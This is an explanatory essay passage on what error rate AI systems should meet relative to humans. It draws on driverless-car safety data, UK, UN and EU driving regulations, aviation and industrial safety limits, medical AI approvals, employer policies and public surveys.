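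An AI system can also replace someone worse than average, or no one. A robotaxi that takes someone home from a bar may replace a drunk driver. In a clinic without a specialist, the alternative to an AI diagnosis may be a long wait or no diagnosis. A single requirement, such as twice the reliability of the average person, would be too strict in those cases and could be too lenient where the system replaces an expert.

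### What a measured tie leaves open

Suppose a person and a system each make 10 errors in 1,000 tasks. On that evidence alone, the system is equally likely to be better or worse than the person, and there is roughly an 18% chance that its true error rate is at least one and a half times the person's. If each had made 100 errors in 10,000 tasks, that chance would be only about 0.2%, though the system would still be equally likely to be better or worse.

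To be 95% confident that the system is no worse than the person, a tester would need to see it make no more than 3 errors when the person makes 10, or about 77 when the person makes 100. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to require a better test result, by a margin that shrinks as the evidence grows, but not a reason to require a lower true error rate than the person's.

Even the Swedish screening trial of more than 100,000 women did not rule out that AI-supported reading increases interval cancers. If we assume that all effects were equally plausible beforehand, the results in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* leave about a one-in-five chance that it does.

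A system that ties with humans on a test is as likely to be better than them as worse, and rejecting a better system does harm. Caution is justified only if there is a reason to worry more about wrongly accepting the system than about wrongly rejecting it. One such reason is that a developer may test many versions and put forward the one with the best score, which was probably due in part to luck. But if a hospital can easily withdraw a system, uncertainty can be a reason to try it on a small scale and collect more data.

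### Who gets hurt and who answers for it

A technology can reduce total harm and still make some people worse off. Koopman and Widen quote the example of driverless cars that kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. This saves 900 lives overall, but puts pedestrians at greater risk from a technology they may never have chosen to use. Koopman and Widen argue that the public is unlikely to accept this, especially if the added risk falls on vulnerable groups such as children, road workers or people with disabilities.

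A strict rule that no group may be worse off could block almost any improvement. If a technology made no difference to any of 20 groups, about half would appear slightly worse off by chance. The rule is more reasonable when the groups are large and the differences are clear. Even then, changing the technology may be better than rejecting it. A car that slowed down more around pedestrians might save the 1,000 occupants without killing the 100 pedestrians.

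Koopman and Widen also argue that a good overall record doesn't excuse a negligent act. A person who has saved 1,000 lives doesn't get "a coupon for one free homicide". If a computer driver runs a red light and kills someone, they would judge it by the same standard as a human driver and hold the manufacturer responsible. This is a good reason to make someone answer for the harm, but it doesn't establish how low the error rate has to be. Still, a manufacturer that has to pay for negligent crashes would have a strong incentive to prevent them.

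### Lives lost while waiting

Human errors continue to do harm while people wait for a better machine. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) estimated how waiting would affect deaths on American roads. It compared allowing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the study's 500 scenarios.

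| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety when they go on sale | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Time to reach 80% of miles driven | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the scenario where self-driving cars are introduced early, they become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. Introducing them early saved more lives than waiting in all 500 scenarios over the long term, and in most of them over the near term.

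These results depend on assumptions that the model can't test. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017) explains that users have to supply the growth in traffic, the future safety of ordinary cars, and how quickly driverless cars spread and improve. They must also decide whether people will travel more and whether companies can upgrade older driverless cars.

The estimate of 1.1 million lives saved depends mostly on the assumption that driverless cars improve faster when more of them are on the road. At the 2024 rate of 39,254 deaths a year, the initial 10% safety advantage alone would save about 196,000 lives over 50 years, even if every car had it. Kalra and Groves found that waiting could save about as many lives only if the cars improved rapidly without widespread use, which they considered implausible.

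Waymo's cars achieved their low rate of injury crashes over 271 million miles, which is less than one ten-thousandth of the distance Americans drive in a year. This suggests that a company can make its cars much safer than human drivers while its fleet is still fairly small, so a strict standard might cause fewer deaths than RAND's figures imply. But a small fleet prevents few deaths, so more people would die if it stayed small after the cars had become safer than human drivers.

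It is also hard to tell when a car is 10% safer. Cars that were 10% safer than human drivers would have to drive about 12 billion miles, or 45 times Waymo's total, to show with 95% confidence that they had fewer fatal crashes. For injury crashes, about 72 million miles would be enough, based on the human crash rate Waymo uses as its benchmark. A regulator could therefore apply RAND's lower threshold to injuries long before deaths.

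Kalra suggested that the best point to introduce driverless cars was probably somewhere between slightly safer than the average driver and nearly perfect. Kalra didn't recommend introducing them as soon as they beat the average driver, because a crash could cause a backlash that halted the industry and led to more deaths in the end. RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse was president of a driverless-vehicle company at the time, and states that neither he nor the companies he had worked for influenced the report.

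Demanding near-perfection can also preserve worse human performance outside transport. Germany's breast screening programme found only about 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, even though two people read each scan, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. In the Swedish trial, AI-supported reading found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the existing method. A rule that any new method must find 95% would have kept the existing method in use.

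### An imperfect second check

An AI system can improve safety even if it is less reliable than the person it works with. Radpour (2026) argues this in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, in response to researchers who judged AI models unsafe for laboratories because none scored above 70% at identifying hazards. If a person notices 80% of hazards, an AI assistant notices 70%, and their misses are independent, only 6% of hazards escape both (20% × 30%). If the person is so tired that they notice only half the hazards, the assistant reduces the share missed from 50% to 15%.

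Some hazards are hard for both people and machines to notice, so their misses are unlikely to be fully independent. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, many of them about unsafe plans, deception or factual errors. People's errors had a correlation of 0.41 with those of two leading AI models, and the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.60 with each other. A person was therefore a more independent check on a model than the other model was.

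With correlated errors, the share of hazards that both miss is

share both miss = m₁m₂ + r × √(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

where m₁ and m₂ are the shares that the person and the assistant each miss, and r is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.41, they both miss 13.5%. The assistant still helps, but less than half as much as it would if their errors were independent.

This calculation assumes that the person is as careful with the assistant as without it. In Shi and colleagues' study, groups of three people working without AI were right on 36.7% of the questions that one model got wrong. When people could see three possible answers from that model, this fell to 20.6%. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison doesn't prove the assistance caused the drop. The last row of the table shows the result if the laboratory assistant reduced the person's chance of noticing the hazards it missed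 by the same proportion.

| Who looks for hazards | Hazards missed |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 20% |
| Person and AI, independent errors | 6% |
| Person and AI, correlation of 0.41 | 13.5% |
| Person and AI, correlation of 0.41 and reliance on the AI | 21% |

In the last case, adding the AI makes safety slightly worse, even if the person acts on every hazard it reports. One way to avoid this is to have people finish their own check before they see the AI's result. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study that did this. The two radiologists couldn't see the AI's results, and any scan the AI scored above a set level went to a group discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This worked better than the usual two readers.

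False alarms can also undermine a second check because they can greatly outnumber real warnings, though Radpour regards them as a minor nuisance compared with missed hazards. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inspections involve a hazard, and the assistant detects 70 of them but also raises a false alarm in 10% of the other 9,900. Staff would get 990 false alarms, about 14 for every real warning, and might start to ignore all the warnings.

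It can also be hard to know when to trust the second opinion. In Shi and colleagues' study, the model was 65.3% accurate and people were 62.5% accurate. Always picking the right answer when either had it would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. But even the best methods they tried for choosing between the two did slightly worse on average than always using whichever was more accurate overall.

In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) considered someone who must predict a number without knowing exactly how accurate the AI is. They proved that giving the AI's prediction some weight is guaranteed to help on average if the AI's predictions are at least somewhat informative and its errors aren't positively correlated with the person's. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee holds only when the AI is accurate enough, and the person inaccurate enough,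 to make up for the correlation. The errors were positively correlated in the forecasting and social science data they examined.

### How the role changes the standard

Uncertainty justifies more caution when a decision is hard to reverse. A company whose translation software turns out to be worse than its translators can go back to them only if it still employs them. The forum post *AI demands unprecedented reliability* argues that AI should be more reliable than any earlier technology, because societies often can't give up useful technologies once they depend on them. It compares AI to the potato in Ireland before the blight. That standard is reasonable for systems that control a country's electricity, but too broad as a general rule. As one commenter noted, search engines are very unreliable and people still find them useful.

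Whether anyone checks the work matters too. If a person checks every output independently, a system that makes more errors than the average worker can still be good enough, as the laboratory example shows. If nobody checks, all its errors get through, and the severity of the worst ones matters much more. Many jobs fall in between, because a person checks the work but relies too much on the machine.

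The argument about shared faults depends on how many places use the same system. If a single clinic uses it and it fails, the effect is much like having one doctor ill. If 500 hospitals use it, the same fault could stop work in all of them on the same morning, even though the average failure rate is no higher. The hospitals could ask the developer for a lower failure rate, or keep enough trained staff to manage without the system, which would use up some of the money it saved.

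## What regulators, courts and the public require

Regulators have already had to choose among these standards, and their choices differ enough that the same machine could pass one test and fail another. British law requires driverless cars to match careful human drivers. Aviation authorities set a maximum rate for each type of dangerous failure in an aircraft, regardless of how reliable people are. Railways compare a new system with the one it replaces.

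### Driving as well as a careful person

Section 2 of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, *Statement of safety principles*, requires the transport secretary to write principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim for safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers", and for British roads to be safer than they would be without self-driving vehicles.

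The phrase "competent and careful driver" comes from the law on human driving. *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, research for the British government, notes that it is already the legal benchmark for judging people. A motorist who falls below that standard is driving carelessly, and one who falls far below it is driving dangerously.

In June 2026 the UK Department for Transport published draft principles in a consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026). Under the draft, driverless cars should match careful and competent drivers but need not outperform them. The department argues that this is already a higher standard than average driving, because the average includes drunk, distracted or careless drivers. The consultation ran until 9 September and the final principles are due before Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the trade body for British insurance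 brokers.

The draft has ten principles, such as obeying traffic laws, anticipating hazards and responding safely to the emergency services. None contains a number. Some people had suggested requiring the cars to have a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department replied that early fleets would drive too few miles to show whether they met such a target, that some police forces' collision records are unreliable, and that the results would arrive only after it had authorised the cars.

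Showing that a self-driving fleet causes fewer deaths than human drivers would take an impractical number of miles, but showing that it causes fewer injuries would take far fewer. At the American rates that Waymo uses, human drivers would have seven or eight injury crashes in 2 million miles, and a fleet as safe as Waymo's would have one or two. Even two would be few enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the fleet was safer than human drivers. British roads are safer, so a British fleet would need more miles, but probably not an impractical number.

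The department plans to judge behaviour instead. It believes that if each vehicle behaves as careful and competent drivers do, the fleet will be as safe as those drivers. This doesn't necessarily follow, because a test can cover only the situations its designers thought of. Waymo's cars had driven many millions of miles before one drove into a flooded road. The Act also requires the transport secretary to report on the fleet's safety every year, which may reveal problems that the tests miss.

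Any comparison with human drivers must use data on British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, though nobody knows their crash rate. The Dutch vehicle authority defines a careful and competent driver more concretely, as someone who drives well enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

### Whose driving counts under the UN rules

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted rules requiring automated driving to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that they were expected to take effect in about a month. But a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to the regulation, which fails if more than a fifth of them do. The regulation therefore can't take effect before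 the end of January 2027.

To win approval, a manufacturer has to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, explains that the evidence must combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, and that manufacturers must keep reporting incidents after the cars go on sale.

The rules do not define the competent and careful driver. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would let manufacturers choose their own definition as long as they explain their choice. One company could use a computer model of an attentive driver, as Waymo has done, and another could use a list of good driving habits. Both could then claim to meet the same standard, even though they had compared their cars with quite different drivers.

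### European rules that demand faster reactions

The European Union's rules, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), are already in force, though the Commission has since amended them. They are much more specific than the British and UN rules. The original text directs manufacturers to consider how cars perform when driven competently and carefully, but some of its tests require more than a person could do.

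One test covers a vehicle that cuts in front of a driverless car. The car must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is more than

minimum time = v ÷ (2β) + ρ + τ ÷ 2

Here v is the speed at which the car is closing on the other vehicle, β is the car's braking deceleration (6 metres per second squared), ρ is the time the car takes to begin braking (0.1 seconds), and τ is the time the brakes take to reach full force (0.3 seconds). At a closing speed of 60 km/h, the minimum is 1.64 seconds. A person with the same brakes would need about 3 seconds, given the 1.5-second reaction time that the regulation elsewhere assumes for human drivers. No driver reacts in 0.1 seconds, though an alert one may well take less than 1.5.

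Under a European rule, if a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle, a self-driving car must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. Waymo says its car in Santa Monica slowed by at least 18 km/h before hitting a child. That is close to the European minimum, though the rule doesn't apply in California.

A footnote also suggests an overall target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, based on European accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Assuming an average speed of 30 miles per hour, the American death rate for 2024 was about 3.6 per 10 million hours. The European figure is only indicative, and manufacturers can use another measure if they can justify it.

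A rate per hour is easier for slow vehicles to meet than a rate per mile. If Waymo's cars averaged 15 miles per hour, their 271.3 million miles took about 18 million hours, and the European target would allow 1.8 deaths. The two fatal crashes known to involve Waymo's driverless cars are roughly in line with the target, but far too few to show whether the cars meet it.

### How courts judge a single act

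In negligence cases, a court asks whether the defendant took as much care as a reasonable person would have. This standard is not a statistical average. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent and experienced one. English courts generally compare doctors with ordinary skilled members of their profession, not with the best.

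Courts also judge particular acts rather than error rates. A driver who runs a red light after 40 years without a crash is still negligent, and a surgeon whose patient dies is not negligent if the operation met the profession's standard. Koopman and Widen propose judging driving software the same way.

Software can't owe damages, so a person it injures usually has to show that the manufacturer was careless or the product defective. This can be hard when even the manufacturer can't explain what the software did. The law professor Ryan Abbott, in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), proposed judging the computer's act as if a person had done it, once the manufacturer has shown that the computer is generally safer than a person. Abbott also suggested that when computers become the usual way to do a job, courts should hold people to the computers' standard. Under Britain's Automated and Electric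 Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer has to pay, and victims don't need to prove fault.

### One catastrophic failure in a billion hours

Aviation rules set failure limits for equipment without reference to human performance. Any failure that could destroy an airliner must be "extremely improbable", which in practice means no more than one per billion flight hours. A single machine running continuously would take about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours.

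The limit of one occurrence per billion flight hours for each potentially catastrophic failure is based on past accident rates. *AMJ 25.1309*, an older European guidance document, starts from a rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth caused by failures of the aircraft's systems. Regulators therefore aimed for no more than one accident per 10 million hours from all system failures combined. Sassofia (2024), an aviation training company, explains that nobody could check this target until they had analysed every system on the aircraft. Regulators assumed, arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failures and divided the target equally among them, which gave one per billion hours for each. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that Europe's aviation regulator plans to apply the same limit to electric air taxis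 that carry passengers over congested areas.

The limit is so strict because many possible failures add up over many hours. If each of the 100 failures happened once per million hours, an aircraft would have a catastrophic failure every 10,000 hours on average, or about once every three years at 3,000 flight hours a year. Under the actual limit, 1,000 such aircraft would have nine catastrophic failures between them in 30 years.

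The limit of one failure in a billion hours applies to each type of catastrophic failure, so it cannot be compared directly with the three errors that pilots make on an average flight, which are rarely catastrophic. IATA counted one fatal accident per 5.8 million flights in 2024. If flights average two and a half hours, that is one fatal accident per 14.5 million hours from all causes, including crew error. Pilots, with all the safeguards around them, therefore cause fatal accidents less often than once per 10 million hours, the rate that regulators allow for all the aircraft's systems together.

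A computer that replaced the pilots would presumably count as one of those systems. If regulators treated a fatal flying error as one of the 100 failures, they would allow the computer at most one such error per billion hours. If crew error causes half of all fatal accidents, or one per 29 million hours, the computer would have to be about 34 times as safe as the crews it replaced, because the rules are stricter for equipment than for people.

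No manufacturer could prove a failure rate below one per billion hours by flying. By the same reasoning as for driverless cars, 95% confidence would require 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take 1,000 aircraft 1,000 years at 3,000 hours each per year. Engineers instead calculate the rate from tests of individual parts and add backups. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, also refers to a requirement that no single failure be catastrophic.

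These calculations are very sensitive to shared faults. If two independent computers each fail once in 10,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. If just 1% of their failures affect both at once, the rate rises to about once in a million hours. Two copies of an AI model would probably share far more of their failures than that. Engineers would also struggle to calculate a failure rate for a model that learned its behaviour from examples, since they can't break it down into parts with known failure rates.

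### Safety levels for industrial equipment

Factories and chemical plants often use IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety equipment. It has four safety integrity levels, each with limits on failure. The limit applies to each time the equipment has to act if it acts only when something goes wrong, as an emergency shutdown system does, and to each hour if it has to work continuously. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* gives the ranges.

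| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion |

The right level depends on the danger. Suppose a reactor at a chemical plant would overheat once every 10 years, and the owner will accept an explosion no more than once in 50,000 years. The shutdown system can then fail no more than once in every 5,000 times it is needed, which requires level 3.

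A person who had to press the shutdown button would probably not be reliable enough. THERP's error rate for a routine operation is 0.3% to 1%, which corresponds to level 2 before any allowance for stress. By SPAR-H's estimates, the error rate for a simple action under extreme stress would be about 0.5%, plus the risk of misdiagnosing the problem. Companies install automatic shutdown systems partly because people can't reach the higher levels.

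Even for equipment, the British safety regulator, HSE, limits how much reliability anyone can claim. The lowest failure rate it accepts for a continuously operating system is one dangerous failure per billion hours. Nuclear analysts similarly set minimum values for human error.

### At least as safe as the old railway

Under the French railway engineering rule GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "at least as good overall"), a new transport system must be at least as safe as a comparable system already in use. Because the rule compares overall safety, one risk may increase if others fall by at least as much.

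Under this rule, software that replaced train drivers would have to match the safety of the whole existing railway, including the warning horns and automatic brakes that protect trains when drivers make mistakes. Software that passed fewer red signals than British drivers do could still be more dangerous if it passed them at higher speeds or in places where the automatic brakes couldn't stop the train in time.

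European Union railway rules allow a similar comparison as one of three ways to show that a change is safe. The other two are following an established code of practice and estimating the risk directly. If a company estimates the risk, technical failures that could kill many people must happen no more than once per billion operating hours, the same limit as in aviation.

Comparing a new system with the old one is practical because accident records already exist. But it also makes the required level of safety depend on how safe the old system was. The safer the old railway was, the safer its replacement must be, even if passengers would accept slightly more risk in exchange for cheaper or more frequent trains. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act makes a similar comparison by requiring driverless cars to make the roads safer than they would otherwise be.

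### An eye test and repeat prescriptions

In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the diabetic eye-disease system described earlier, after a trial with fixed targets of detecting at least 85% of cases and correctly clearing at least 82.5% of patients without the disease. The system met both targets, but the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate of 87.2% ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true rate could be below 85%.

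Specialists at an image-reading centre graded detailed photographs and scans to provide the correct answers, so the trial shows how closely the system matched careful graders. Because no doctors examined the same patients for comparison, it does not show whether the system was more accurate than an ordinary eye doctor.

A target that allows the system to miss 15% of cases is more reasonable than it seems next to aviation's, because the disease usually develops slowly, patients should have another test within a year or so, and many people with diabetes don't get their eyes examined at all. Suppose 1,000 patients have the disease and specialists would detect 95% of the cases they see. If only half the patients visit a specialist, 475 learn that they have it. Testing all 1,000 with the AI system at their regular clinic would find 872. The specialists would find more only if at least 92% of the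 patients went to see them.

States can also give AI a role in treatment. In January 2026, Politico reported that Utah was letting a company called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions without a doctor approving each renewal. The trial covered about 190 common drugs and excluded painkillers and drugs for attention deficit disorder. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each drug class.

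If the doctors found no errors in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%. The company also told the state that its AI had chosen the same treatment as doctors in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. This is weak evidence about renewals, because treating a new complaint is a different task.

### Workplace rules at Reuters and BP

Employers also set their own standards. Kahn (2025) reports in *Companies want AI to be better than the average human* that the news agency Reuters has committed not to use an AI tool to produce news unless its average error rate is lower than that of people doing the same task. Reuters began using AI to translate stories after concluding that it made fewer errors than human translators.

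This rule is clear and requires an employer to find out how often its own staff err. But because it relies on an average, it would allow a translation tool that made half as many errors as people, even if the tool occasionally dropped the word "not" from a sentence about a court verdict.

The oil company BP gave a language model the exam that its safety engineers have to pass, to see whether the model could advise them. The model scored 92%, above the average for people, but BP wasn't confident enough to use it because its experts couldn't tell why the model had got the other 8% wrong or how often people would have missed the same questions.

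BP could answer the second question by checking its engineers' exam papers, if it has kept them. If engineers usually get those questions right, they have a reasonable chance of noticing the model's bad advice. If they usually get them wrong too, the model is dangerous as an adviser, because both would make the same mistake.

### How much error people will accept

Many people expect fewer errors from AI than from humans. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold et al., 2023) reports a survey of radiology department staff at a Copenhagen hospital, conducted after an AI system misjudged a patient's knee X-ray. On average, staff would accept an error rate of 11.3% from people but only 6.8% from AI. The survey covered a single department and a low-risk task, so the figures may not apply to cancer screening or to other hospitals.

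The researchers suggested that staff might distrust AI in general, fear unfamiliar kinds of error, and forgive a program less readily than a colleague they like. They didn't test these explanations. Fear of unfamiliar errors is the easiest to defend, since existing checks are designed for human mistakes.

People seem to demand an even larger improvement from driverless cars. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How safe is safe enough for self-driving vehicles?*, asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Some answered about human drivers and others about driverless cars. To be as tolerable as human driving, driverless cars had to be four to five times as safe. Half of the respondents wanted the risk to be about 100 times lower than today.

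Four to five times as safe means 75% to 80% fewer deaths or injuries. Waymo's cars meet that standard for injury crashes in the company's own comparison, which found 82% fewer. They miss it if the Insurance Institute's lower crash rate for San Francisco is used as the baseline, which makes the reduction 68%. They are not close to 100 times as safe in either comparison.

People's answers to such questions may differ from what they do when a driverless taxi is cheap and available. The answers also depend on the wording. In British government workshops, participants were more willing to accept "careful and competent" as the standard once they understood that it was higher than the standard of the average driver. When an earlier British consultation proposed this standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a higher standard, and others doubted that the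 cars could meet this one.

Drivers' confidence in themselves is another likely reason. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, ran three studies with 4,566 people and attributed the high demands partly to a dislike of relying on algorithms and partly to people's belief that they drive better than average. Someone who expects to have half as many crashes as the average driver will see a car that is 30% safer than average as less safe than their own driving.

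Many drivers must be wrong about how safe they are. In a 1981 study of 161 students, Ola Svenson found that 88% of the Americans and 77% of the Swedes considered themselves safer than the median driver in their group, though at most half of any group can be.

Most drivers can be safer than average, because a minority of dangerous drivers raises the average crash rate. If 10% of drivers cause half of all crashes, the other 90% have a crash rate 44% below the average, and a driverless car would have to be 44% safer than average just to match them. It is reasonable for those drivers to ask for better than average human performance, even if many of them also overestimate their own skill.
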